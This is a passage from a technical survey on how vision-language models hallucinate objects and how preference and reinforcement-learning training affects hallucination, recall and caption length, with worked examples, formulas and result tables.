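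Evaluators can detect a model that ignores the image by asking the same question about two similar images. For example, they can ask "Is there a man beside the bicycle?" about two photographs of the same street, one with a man and one without, and give credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50% on single questions but zero on pairs.

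Question-level accuracy on HallusionBench, which includes original and edited figures, is one such score. A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every figure that goes with it. Three of the papers report this score for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Source | No preference training | DPO | mDPO | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4.0% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.3% (SymMPO) |
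| Li and colleagues | 12.3% | 22.6% | 13.2% | 24.8% (MISP-DPO) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13.9% | 16.7% | – | 26.4% (P²-DPO) |

The starting scores differ because the papers ran the test differently, so scores can be compared only within each row. SymMPO did no better than DPO, although SymMPO's training resembles this test most closely. P²-DPO did much better than DPO, which is some of the best evidence that an image-based method improved how the model uses images.

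Even paired accuracy can rise without better use of the image. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% for the street with the man and 60% for the street without him. It answers yes both times and fails the pair. If training divides the odds of "yes" by 3 for every image, the probabilities become 75% and 33%, and the model passes. The man's presence still multiplies the odds of "yes" by 6, as it did before training.

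To detect this, one can measure how much the swap changes the log-odds of "yes":

$$D = \log \frac{\pi(\text{yes} \mid m,q)}{\pi(\text{no} \mid m,q)} - \log \frac{\pi(\text{yes} \mid m',q)}{\pi(\text{no} \mid m',q)}$$

Here $m$ is the photograph with the man and $m'$ is the one without him. In the example, $D$ is $\ln 6$, or 1.79, both before and after training, because the general shift towards "no" cancels. A higher $D$ would mean that the man's presence makes more difference to the answer. It could also mean that the model had become more confident in all its answers, right and wrong, so evaluators should report $D$ with paired accuracy.

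## Whether trained models see better or name fewer objects

A trained model can hallucinate less in its descriptions without using the image any better if it says less, which can mean writing shorter text, naming fewer distinct objects or giving less useful answers.

A description's length does not determine how many real objects it names. Suppose the original model describes the street with the red bicycle in three sentences, saying that a red bicycle stands against a brick wall, a lamp post stands on the left, and a man, who is not in the image, waits beside the bicycle. "A red bicycle, a brick wall and a lamp post" is much shorter but names every real object. A trained model could instead write three sentences of the same total length about the bicycle's colour, frame and position, and leave out the lamp post. That omission would matter to a reader looking for somewhere to lock up another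 bicycle, but not to one who only wants to know the bicycle's colour.

### When a model stops writing

*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) traces some hallucinations to models that write for too long. LLaVA's training descriptions often contain details too fine for the model to make out. Wherever the training text continues, supervised fine-tuning lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so the model learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can see.

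They tested what changes the probability of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token at the ends of sentences. Adding noise to the image raised this probability, so the model was more likely to stop when there was less to describe. Placing a random second image beside the first lowered it, as did hiding the first 30 tokens of the description. They conclude that the model compares its text with the image to determine whether the description is complete, and that overly detailed training data weakens this ability.

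Their remedy, selective EOS supervision, leaves EOS out of the calculation wherever the training text continues. If $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $y$ is the next token in the training text, its probability becomes

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k \neq \mathrm{EOS}} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose that after "A red bicycle stands against a wall." the model gives EOS a probability of 40% and "The" and "A" 30% each, and the training text continues with "The". An ordinary training step would raise "The" and lower both "A" and EOS. If EOS is left out of the calculation, "The" and "A" have 50% each, and the step still raises "The" but lowers only "A". Where the training text ends, EOS stays in the calculation, so the model still learns when to stop.

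The table shows four models before and after this training on 23,000 detailed descriptions.

| Model | Words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 101 → 80 | 50.0 → 40.2 | 15.4 → 12.3 | 77.1 → 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 101 → 85 | 47.2 → 36.8 | 13.0 → 11.4 | 77.3 → 75.3 |
| Original LLaVA, 7B | 58 → 40 | 35.4 → 27.0 | 13.8 → 13.2 | 64.8 → 57.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2, 7B | 87 → 62 | 38.0 → 27.0 | 11.1 → 9.8 | 66.3 → 66.6 |

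MiniGPT-v2 wrote 29% fewer words without losing any recall, so shorter text doesn't necessarily mention fewer real objects. But the original LLaVA's recall fell by nearly 8 points while its CHAIRi hardly changed, so fewer of its captions contained a hallucination mainly because they mentioned fewer objects.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, stopping sooner removed mostly false objects. Of the objects dropped from the original captions, 72% were hallucinated, compared with about 27% of all objects in those captions. The new captions still lost one real object for every two or three hallucinated ones. Cutting off the captions, or making EOS more likely during the untrained model's generation, also reduced hallucination, but with a worse balance between hallucination and recall.

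This training hardly improved the model's answers to direct questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on POPE was 85.9 before training and 86.0 after. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at the right time addresses only one source of hallucination.

Length may be a proxy for another cause of hallucination. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that a model invents objects when it has run out of recognizable ones but still tries to give a complete answer. When they cropped images to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe, hallucinations appeared earlier in the response. The same happened when they put two sentences of accurate description in the prompt and asked for other details. They measured the position of hallucinations relative to the length of the response, so their results show when hallucinations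 occur but not how many there are.

Length also affects hallucinations that don't involve objects. *Hal-Eval* (2024) reports that all the models it tested hallucinated more in long responses, and that invented events became markedly more common.

### Comparing captions of equal length

If longer captions contain more hallucinations, models can be compared at the same caption length. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced a method for this, LeHaCE, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (2024). They gave twelve models 25 different instructions to describe the same 256 COCO images. The instructions produced captions of very different lengths, and each model's hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with average length. The correlation between length and CHAIRi was between 0.75 and 0.99.

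LeHaCE fits a line to these points for each model:

$$h(\ell) = \alpha + \beta \ell$$

Here $h(\ell)$ is the estimated hallucination rate for captions of $\ell$ words, and the slope $\beta$ is the increase in that rate for each extra word. The table gives CHAIRi for three of the models.

| Model | At 20 words | At 80 words | Increase per 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
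| LLaVA | 7.2 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0.5 |

InstructBLIP hallucinates far less than LLaVA in short captions but slightly more in long ones. On a benchmark that lets each model write at its usual length, InstructBLIP could therefore appear more accurate because its answers are short.

The line needs several instructions to be reliable. Wei and colleagues found that results based on three were sometimes less stable than a plain average, while five or more were usually enough. LeHaCE also doesn't measure how many objects a caption names, so it treats 80 words about one bicycle the same as 80 words about the whole street. *HallE-Control* (2023) had already reported coverage, average length and the number of objects alongside hallucination, which shows such differences but doesn't correct for them.

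### Comparing captions of equal recall

Lee instead compares models that name the same share of the objects actually in the images. The study covers four models trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, trained on claim-by-claim checks; CHAIR-DPO, trained on CHAIRi scores; CSR, which graded its own sentences with help from CLIP; and HA-DPO, trained on corrected descriptions. All four described the same 500 COCO images.

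| Model | Words | Recall | Real categories per caption | Hallucinated categories per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90 | 80.5% | 2.36 | 0.85 |
| RLAIF-V | 93 | 68.4% | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 | 65.1% | 1.91 | 0.15 |
| CSR | 75 | 66.0% | 1.92 | 0.25 |
| HA-DPO | 84 | 76.2% | 2.22 | 0.61 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average number of object categories and the share that are hallucinated. All four models name fewer real categories and fewer hallucinated ones, although their captions stay fairly long. RLAIF-V dropped about two hallucinated categories for every real one. F1 did not improve significantly for any of the four.

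To find out how much of the improvement could come from naming fewer objects, Lee made the original model stop earlier. The method adds a constant $b$, called an EOS bias, to the logit of EOS at every step. Suppose that after "A red bicycle stands against a wall." the model gives "A" a probability of 50% and EOS 20%. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the model continues with "A" and may then mention a man who isn't in the image. A bias of 1 multiplies the weight of EOS by about 2.7, from 0.20 to 0.54. This is more than the 0.50 for "A", so the caption ends after the bicycle.

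With greedy decoding, a positive bias can only cut a caption short, without changing the words before the cut. The model processes the image as before, so any fall in hallucination comes from the caption being shorter.

Increasing the bias step by step gives a series of shorter captions with lower recall and, usually, less hallucination. Lee calls this the stopping curve. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ a trained one, $H$ is a model's hallucination rate, $R$ its recall and $S_0(r)$ the original model's hallucination rate when it stops early enough to have recall $r$, then

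$$\Delta_{\mathrm{raw}} = H(\pi_0) - H(\pi), \qquad \Delta_S = S_0(R(\pi)) - H(\pi), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\mathrm{raw}}}$$

The raw gain $\Delta_{\mathrm{raw}}$ is the improvement papers usually report. The stopping-controlled gain $\Delta_S$ is the improvement that remains at equal recall. The stopping share $s$ is the part of the raw gain that early stopping reproduces.

RLAIF-V lowers CHAIRi from 14.39% to 3.39%, a drop of 11.00 points. When the original model stops early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall, its CHAIRi is about 7.65%, still 4.26 points higher than RLAIF-V's. Stopping early therefore accounts for $1 - 4.26/11.00$, or 61%, of the drop.

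Lee chose the bias on half of the images and compared the models on the other half, so that the bias could not fit chance features of the images used for the comparison. Lee repeated this with several random splits and also ran the test on another 500 COCO images and on AMBER.

| Model | Raw gain, points | Gain at equal recall, points | Stopping share | Share on other COCO images | Share on AMBER |
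|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 | 61% | 58% | 20% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% | 61% | 64% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% | 74% | 103% |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 | 164% | 74% | 115% |

A share above 100% means the original model hallucinated less than the trained one when stopped at the same recall. HA-DPO's shares are very uncertain because its raw gain is small. For the other three models, early stopping reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain on COCO.

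These shares estimate how much hallucination would disappear if the original model lost the same amount of recall in a very simple way. They don't mean that the trained models stop early. RLAIF-V writes slightly more than the original model.

Matching captions by length instead of recall would have hidden most of this effect. When Lee shortened the original captions to the trained model's average length, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the gain. It reproduced none of the gain for RLAIF-V, whose captions were no shorter than the originals.

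### Why the result depends on the measure

On AMBER, stopping earlier accounts for only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain. Its CHAIR score improved by 4.46 points over the original model's, and 3.58 points of that improvement remained when the two models were compared at equal coverage. The original model's Cover score had to drop by only 1.8 points, from 51.8% to 50.0%, to match RLAIF-V's. On COCO, RLAIF-V's recall fell by 12 points.

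The AMBER and COCO results may differ because RLAIF-V kept naming the background elements that AMBER counts but left out smaller objects that COCO counts. The published averages don't show which kinds of objects it lost. A method can therefore appear to preserve coverage on AMBER and still omit many real objects on COCO.

The remaining gains on COCO also look different if we count hallucinated mentions instead of dividing them by all mentions. The next table compares each trained model with the original model at about the same recall. The hallucinated mentions are calculated from the other averages.

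| Model | Words, trained and original | Object mentions, trained and original | CHAIRi, trained and original | Hallucinated mentions per caption, trained and original | CHAIRs, trained and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 and 52 | 5.5 and 4.6 | 3.4 and 7.7 | 0.19 and 0.35 | 14.8 and 22.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 and 48 | 5.9 and 4.2 | 3.9 and 6.3 | 0.23 and 0.26 | 14.0 and 18.6 |
| CSR | 75 and 49 | 6.2 and 4.3 | 5.5 and 6.8 | 0.34 and 0.29 | 21.0 and 20.0 |

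RLAIF-V does better than the shortened original captions on every measure of hallucination. CSR has a lower CHAIRi than the shortened captions, but slightly more hallucinated mentions per caption and a slightly higher share of captions with a hallucination (CHAIRs). Its CHAIRi is lower because it mentions real objects more often. CHAIR-DPO has a clearly lower CHAIRs than the shortened captions, but only slightly fewer hallucinated mentions.

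The untrained model can also do better than the stopping curve. When Lee asked it to describe the images briefly, its CHAIRi fell to 11.5% while recall stayed at 79.0%. Stopping early at that recall gave 13.2%, although the difference could be due to chance. On AMBER, the brief prompt was significantly better than early stopping. A better way of shortening captions might therefore reproduce more of a trained model's gain.

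### Making the trained models write more

If a trained model omits objects only because it stops too soon, making it continue should bring them back. Lee tested this with a negative EOS bias, which makes stopping less likely. The table shows results for the longest captions that were still useful, meaning that no more than 5% of them reached the 512-token limit.

| Model | Words | Categories per caption | Added mentions that name a new category | Lost recall recovered |
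|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2.16 → 2.17 | 6 of 93 | 2% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 2.06 → 2.13 | 38 of 989 | 9% |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 19 of 529 | 4% |

About 95% of the new mentions repeated a category that the caption had already named. In one example, RLAIF-V had described a bride and groom with a cake, and the extra sentence described a lovely moment as they enjoyed their cake. On AMBER, the three models recovered somewhat more of their lost coverage, between 8% and 24%.

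The evidence is strongest for CHAIR-DPO, whose captions became 50% longer but mentioned almost no new objects. Even the strongest bias added only five words per caption for RLAIF-V, so the test provides little evidence of what it would mention in a much longer description. HA-DPO, by contrast, recovered 58% of its lost recall on COCO, but it had lost only 4.5 points.

Telling users to ask for longer answers would therefore probably not solve the problem. However, Lee used only one prompt, so a follow-up question such as "What else is on the left?" might still get the model to mention a lamp post it had left out.

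### Testing whether they see better

A gain at equal recall shows that a model is better at choosing which objects to mention, but it could be choosing them from the text alone. To test this more directly, Lee also measures how training changed the log-probability of each object word in the original model's captions, given the same image and preceding text. Training that improves accuracy should lower the log-probability of hallucinated objects more than that of real ones. Lee then repeats the measurement with a different photograph. If the difference between real and hallucinated objects remains, it comes from the wording of the caption.

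| Model | Change for real objects | Change for hallucinated objects | Difference, correct image | Difference, wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | +0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

RLAIF-V made hallucinated objects about 1,000 times less likely and real objects about 15 times less likely (geometric means). Most of the difference disappeared when it was given the wrong image, so its choice of objects depends on the photograph. Some of the drop for real objects may reflect style, because the captions came from the original model and RLAIF-V might have introduced the same objects in other words.

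CHAIR-DPO separated real from hallucinated objects as well with the wrong photograph as with the right one. It seems to have learned which objects are likely to be hallucinated after a given text. In the street example, it would have made "man" less likely after "A red bicycle stands against a wall", whether or not the picture showed a man. CSR and HA-DPO also show no sign of relying more on the image.

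RLAIF-V's result doesn't necessarily mean that it perceives more. Suppose the original model has strong visual support for a real lamp post and weak support for an invented man, but mentions both. Training could raise the support an object needs before the model mentions it, so that the model omits the man and keeps the lamp post. It would then make better use of visual information it already had. The higher threshold would also exclude real objects with weak support, which fits the fall in recall.

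Results on direct questions also suggest that training did not improve the recognition of objects. On POPE, Lee's adjustment for yes-bias closely reproduced the accuracy of all four trained models, and the adjusted and trained models gave the same answer to at least 94% of the questions. If training had improved recognition, the trained models should have done better than the adjusted one. None of the four changed significantly on MMStar either, a test of 1,500 multiple-choice questions on perception, reasoning, science and mathematics. The original model answered 32.9% of these correctly. RLAIF-V's estimated change was +0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +2.7, so a small improvement remains possible.

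The evidence partly supports both sides. RLAIF-V keeps a gain at equal recall and relies on the image when choosing which objects to name. CHAIR-DPO also keeps some advantage at equal recall, but apparently without relying more on the image. However, the original model could match much of the reported gain on COCO by leaving out the same share of real objects, and none of the four models got better at answering questions about what is in a picture.

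### Restoring objects from the original captions

The original model's captions still name 46% to 48% of the real categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. Lee uses this to add objects back without any training, a method called base-guided restoration:

1. Both the original and the trained model describe the image.
2. A program lists the object categories that only the original caption names.
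3. Each one gets a score, which is the log-probability the original model gave to the first token of its first mention.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the program adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." to the trained model's caption.

In one image, CHAIR-DPO's caption includes a person and a bicycle, and the original model's caption also includes a handbag. The handbag's score is −0.45 (a probability of 64%), which is above CHAIR-DPO's threshold of −1.71 (18%), so the handbag is added back. Lee chose each model's threshold on the first set of images so that its recall would match the original model's, then applied it unchanged to the second set. The table shows the results on the second set, with the hallucination rate for distinct objects.

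| Model | Recall | Hallucinated categories | Added categories that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.1% | 26.9% | – |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 45% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 41% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 45% |

Restoration returns recall to within one point of the original, but it also brings back most of the hallucinations. More than half of the categories it adds are false. In a picture of a parking lot, for example, the method correctly restored a truck to RLAIF-V's caption but also added a car and a fire hydrant that weren't there.

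The restored captions still contain a smaller share of hallucinated categories than the original model's. For CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the improvement is only one or two points, and stopping the original model slightly early does about as well at the same recall. A stricter threshold gives a better balance between recall and hallucination. When Lee aimed for a recall halfway between those of the trained and original models, 12.1% of RLAIF-V's categories were hallucinated, compared with 17.5% for the original model stopped at the same recall. CHAIR-DPO had a similar advantage, 12.0% against 16.4%, but CSR's was too small to be certain.

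Preference training removed the less reliable part of the descriptions. Only about 40% of the categories that appear in the original caption but not in the trained model's are real, compared with 73% of all categories in the original captions. A model that could tell which of the dropped objects were real would have kept them.

The original model's confidence helps somewhat to distinguish real from false categories among those that only the original caption names. In a random pair of one real and one false category, the real one has the higher score 68% to 69% of the time. With the wrong image, this falls to 52% to 54%, close to chance. The scores therefore contain visual information, but too little to be a reliable check. An independent detector might do better.

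### How far the findings extend

Lee's results come only from LLaVA-1.5-7B, with greedy decoding and a single prompt for detailed descriptions. The two sets of COCO images are separate but similar. The study covers only objects, not colours, counts or positions. The balance between hallucination and recall may differ in newer models.

The results also depend on which trained models are included. Lee left out POVID because it didn't lower recall in the study's tests. Its recall was 81.4%, slightly above the original model's, but it improved CHAIRi by only 0.7 points and worsened the CHAIR score on AMBER. Lee also left out OPA-DPO and a version of TPR for technical reasons. The mDPO study found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated less on AMBER with no loss of coverage, but RLAIF-V shows that such a result doesn't guarantee stable recall on COCO.

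Lee makes no claim about what caused the improvement. A stopping share of 61% means early stopping can reproduce 61% of the gain, but the trained model may have improved in another way. Finding the cause would require changing the training itself, for example by using pairs in which both responses name the same number of real objects, and checking whether the gain remains.

In September 2026, Fazli and colleagues reported the same pattern for methods applied while a model generates text rather than during training. The gains from these methods also did not reliably carry over to MMStar.

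### Whether the answers are less useful

Lower recall doesn't necessarily make captions worse for readers. RLAIF-V's captions name 0.36 fewer real categories and 0.69 fewer hallucinated ones than the original captions. If a hallucination harms a reader as much as an omission does, the trained model's captions are clearly better. The original captions would be preferable only if a hallucination did at most about half as much harm as an omission. This calculation treats all objects as equally important, which they rarely are. Someone who wants to cross the street, for example, needs to know about a car more than a handbag.

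The studies by Lee and by Yue and colleagues use automatic measures, so they don't show how people would judge the trade-off. Human and model ratings from earlier studies show that usefulness can change independently of hallucination and object recall. In the blind test of LLaVA-RLHF, people preferred the trained model's answers even though hallucinated answers were no less common. RLAIF-V got better overall ratings from GPT-4 than the original LLaVA-1.5, even though it names fewer real objects on COCO. Those ratings also covered questions that didn't ask for descriptions, and GPT-4 may score omissions differently from people.

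A more direct test would give people a task that depends on the description, such as finding an object in a room or deciding whether a street is safe to cross. Comparing the trained and original models at equal recall would show whether the trained model's choice of objects helps, and comparing them at their usual recall would show whether users need the objects it leaves out.

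## Rewarding coverage together with accuracy

If a reward penalizes false claims and gives no credit for true ones, as RLAIF-V's does, a model can avoid the penalty by saying nothing. This may be one reason trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 name fewer real objects than the original model. Several recent methods therefore also give credit for describing what is in the image.

### Why silence is the safe choice

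Suppose a model correctly estimates a 70% chance that a street scene contains a lamp post. The table compares two reward rules, both of which give zero for leaving the lamp post out.

| Rule | If the claim is true | If it is false | Expected reward for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0 | −1 | 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.3 |
| Credit and penalty | +1 | −1 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4 |

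Under the first rule, even an object with a 99% chance of being there has an expected reward of −0.01, so silence always does at least as well. Under the second rule, mentioning the lamp post is better. If a true claim earns $g$ and a false one costs $h$, mentioning an object with probability $p$ pays when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

If the credit for a correct mention equals the penalty for a wrong one, the confidence threshold for mentioning an object is 50%. If the penalty is three times the credit, the threshold rises to 75%, and mentioning the lamp post no longer increases the expected reward.

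Rewarding precision, the share of named objects that are real, still discourages a model from naming objects it is unsure about. A caption that names three certain objects has a precision of 100%, and adding a lamp post that is 70% likely to be real lowers the expected precision to 92.5%.

The F1 score also counts recall. If a caption names $N$ objects, $T$ of them real, and the image contains $M$, then $F_1 = 2T/(N+M)$. Adding an object with probability $p$ raises the expected score when

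$$\frac{2(T+p)}{N+M+1} > \frac{2T}{N+M}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{T}{N+M} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

A caption that correctly names three of five objects has an F1 of 0.75, so adding another object raises the expected F1 if the probability that it is in the image is above 37.5%. This threshold never exceeds 50%. An F1 reward therefore prevents the model from naming nothing, but it can also favour naming an object that is probably not there.

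### An F1 reward for captions

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, compared a precision reward with an F1 reward. They used PPO with a frozen InstructBLIP model, training only a soft prompt (20 learned vectors placed before the instruction) and a small layer that predicts rewards.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | CHAIRs |
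|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision (1 − CHAIRi) | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The precision reward cut recall by more than two thirds. The F1 reward gave almost the same precision and kept nearly all of the recall, so naming fewer real objects can't explain the improvement. The average caption shrank from 110 tokens to 81, but most of the lost text evidently did not name real COCO objects.

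The reward and the test both used COCO's object categories, so the model was trained on the same measure used to evaluate it. Each result also comes from a single training run. When an object detector, rather than human annotators, supplied the lists of real objects, CHAIRs was 22.3%, still far below the original rate.

### DOPA: labels for absent objects too

SCAPO (subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimization), the method in *Beyond Saying Less*, rewards each part of a sentence separately. It requires information about which objects are present and which are absent, but ordinary annotations usually list only objects that are present. These lists are incomplete, so a missing label doesn't prove that an object is absent.

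The researchers therefore built a dataset called DOPA (dense object presence and absence), which marks each of 160 object labels as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO training images, for a total of 800,000 judgments. The labels name objects that the model often mentioned in its own descriptions, and a list of 894 aliases maps different words to the same label. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger vision-language model, made the judgments, with special instructions for difficult labels such as "chair" and "bench".

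DOPA could check an average of 5.1 objects per response, compared with 2.7 using COCO's own labels, so more true statements could earn credit. Training needed only a table lookup for each object, with no calls to a judge model.

People checked 30 random images for each label, and the researchers revised the instructions and drew new samples until they found no errors. This is a weak check for missed objects, because the average label is present in only 7% of the images and a sample of 30 would include about two of those. If the labeler overlooked a lamp post, the training would penalize the model for correctly mentioning it.

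### The reward for each part of a sentence

For part $j$ of a response, let $n^{\mathrm{new}}$ be the number of real objects it names for the first time and $n^{\mathrm{hal}}$ the number of false ones. With the published settings, the reward is

$$r_j = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } n^{\mathrm{hal}} > 0 \\ -0.1 & \text{if the part names no object on the list} \\ \min(n^{\mathrm{new}}, 1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

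A part that only repeats real objects receives no reward, and a part that names no object receives a small penalty, which discourages filler. Suppose the model describes a street with no man in it as "A red bicycle is parked outside, a man waits beside it, and the mood is calm". The second part hallucinates the man, and the third receives the small penalty because it names no object.

| Part | New real objects | False objects | Reward |
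|---|---|---|---|
| "A red bicycle is parked outside" | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| "a man waits beside it" | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| "and the mood is calm" | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

If the last part were "and the bicycle looks new", its reward would be 0, because the caption has already named the bicycle. If it were "and a lamp post stands on the left", its reward would be +1.

SCAPO uses these rewards directly as advantages, the numbers that determine how strongly a training step raises or lowers each token's probability. The published runs make one update per batch of responses. Apart from the KL penalty, that update moves the model's parameters in the direction

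$$\frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{tok}}}\sum_j r_j \sum_{t \in T_j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $T_j$ contains the tokens in part $j$ and $N_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the total number of tokens. The update makes the words about the bicycle more likely and those about the man less likely. RLHF-V's segment weighting also concentrated training on particular words, but it relied on human corrections.

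GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method, instead gives every token in a response the same advantage. It computes this advantage by sampling several responses to a prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. If the example caption's reward were the average of its three parts, −0.03, and the group's average were 0.4, the update would also make the true words about the bicycle less likely.

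SCAPO's rule has the odd effect of encouraging the model to mention uncertain objects separately. A lamp post with a 70% chance of being real has an expected reward of +0.4 in a part of its own. Adding it to the part about the bicycle would lower that part's expected reward from 1 to 0.4, because a second real object earns no extra credit and a false one cancels the credit for the bicycle.

### Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

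The SCAPO researchers compared methods with a caption score, which is the F1 score with all images pooled.

| Training | AMBER caption score | AMBER yes/no accuracy | COCO caption score, DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 83.9 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 66.5 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4 | 65.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 51.4 |
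| SCAPO | 82.8 | 87.4 | 78.7 |

DPO raised the AMBER caption score slightly but lowered yes/no accuracy by 12 points. GRPO scored below the untrained model even though it used the same DOPA labels as SCAPO, so better labels alone were not enough to improve the model.

The researchers ran all of these methods themselves, so every method started from the same model, but they may have tuned their own method more carefully. They also replaced the other methods' usual training data. OPA-DPO, for example, normally uses corrections from GPT-4V, but here Qwen3.6-27B annotated the preference data. The last column favours SCAPO because its test labels came from the same procedure as its training labels. AMBER is a fairer test because it uses human annotations.

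SCAPO's gain on AMBER comes almost entirely from coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The share of named objects that were false hardly changed, falling from 4.9% to 4.8%. Because the descriptions named more objects, these figures imply about 12% more false objects per image. The added coverage is useful, but a reader who wants fewer false statements would not have benefited on this test.

Hallucination fell somewhat elsewhere. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a drop of six answers out of 96. On COCO with DOPA labels, the share of false objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%.

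On the yes/no questions, training accounts for only 0.5 points of SCAPO's 3.5-point gain. SCAPO's model described the image before answering, whereas the untrained model scored 83.9% without doing so. When the untrained model also wrote its own description first, it scored 86.9%.

Another experiment replaced the separate rewards with a single caption score for the whole response. This raised coverage, but it also raised the share of false objects to 17%. The threshold of half the F1 score may explain the increase, since the reward would favour including many doubtful objects. Nguyen and colleagues' F1 reward reduced hallucination, but they started from a model that produced many more false objects and trained far fewer parameters.

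SCAPO also helped a newer model, Qwen3-VL, though by less. Its AMBER caption score rose from 76.0 to 78.8.

### What a closed list leaves out

DOPA's labels cover 160 kinds of objects. If "drain cover" is not among them, a phrase that names only a drain cover gets the −0.1 penalty even if the image contains one. Like CHAIR, the reward does not account for colours, numbers or positions.

The researchers used FaithScore to look for losses outside the vocabulary. It has a language model split responses into facts and check them without a fixed list. When prompted for detailed descriptions, the untrained model gave 41.6 facts per response and the model trained with GRPO gave 31.7. SCAPO kept roughly the original number and improved the faithfulness score, so it doesn't seem to have gained coverage of listed objects by dropping everything else.

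### Other ways to reward detail

Questions can measure coverage without a list of objects. CapRL, a method from 2025, has a text-only model answer questions about an image using only the caption, and rewards the caption for each correct answer. This rewards detail but does not penalize false statements that no question covers. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a second reward for the share of the caption's claims that the image supports. They tested each reward on Qwen3-VL-2B. The table shows results on images from OCRBench, which tests reading text, and ChartQA, which tests reading charts.

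| Reward | OCRBench, questions answered | OCRBench, accuracy of claims | ChartQA, questions answered | ChartQA, accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 82.3 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Coverage only | 47.9 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| Accuracy only | 40.5 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| Both | 55.3 | 83.1 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

Rewarding accuracy alone lowered detail by almost 10 points on OCRBench but did not lower it on ChartQA. Rewarding both coverage and accuracy gave the most detail on both tests.

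However, a recall reward isn't always enough to keep captions informative. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with rewards for precision, recall and language quality. A caption loses the language reward if it is less than half or more than twice as long as a reference caption. The table includes DCScore, which measures both accuracy and completeness. DCScore comes from *Painting with Words* (2025), which also introduced a method, earlier than BalCapRL, that rewards both.

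| Version | DCScore | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 203 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 152 |
| No length limits | 39.0 | 81 |
| Upper length limit only | 39.4 | 80 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 375 |

Without a minimum length, captions became much shorter even though the model still received a recall reward. With the minimum in place, removing the recall reward hardly changed DCScore. In this experiment, the minimum length did more than the recall reward to maintain coverage.

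A minimum length can lead to padding, so Ye and colleagues count a claim as correct only if it concerns something a person could point to in the image. Without this rule, the model filled a description of three stone blocks with remarks about balance, harmony and the beauty of nature, and DCScore fell to 39.2. The last row of the table shows that dropping the language reward improved DCScore, but the captions became nearly three times as long as the originals and did much worse in comparisons of overall quality.

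Coverage rewards are also used for video. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines claim-level precision and recall in its reward, and reports that the full reward balances the two better than rewarding either one alone.

### Weighing an omission against a false claim

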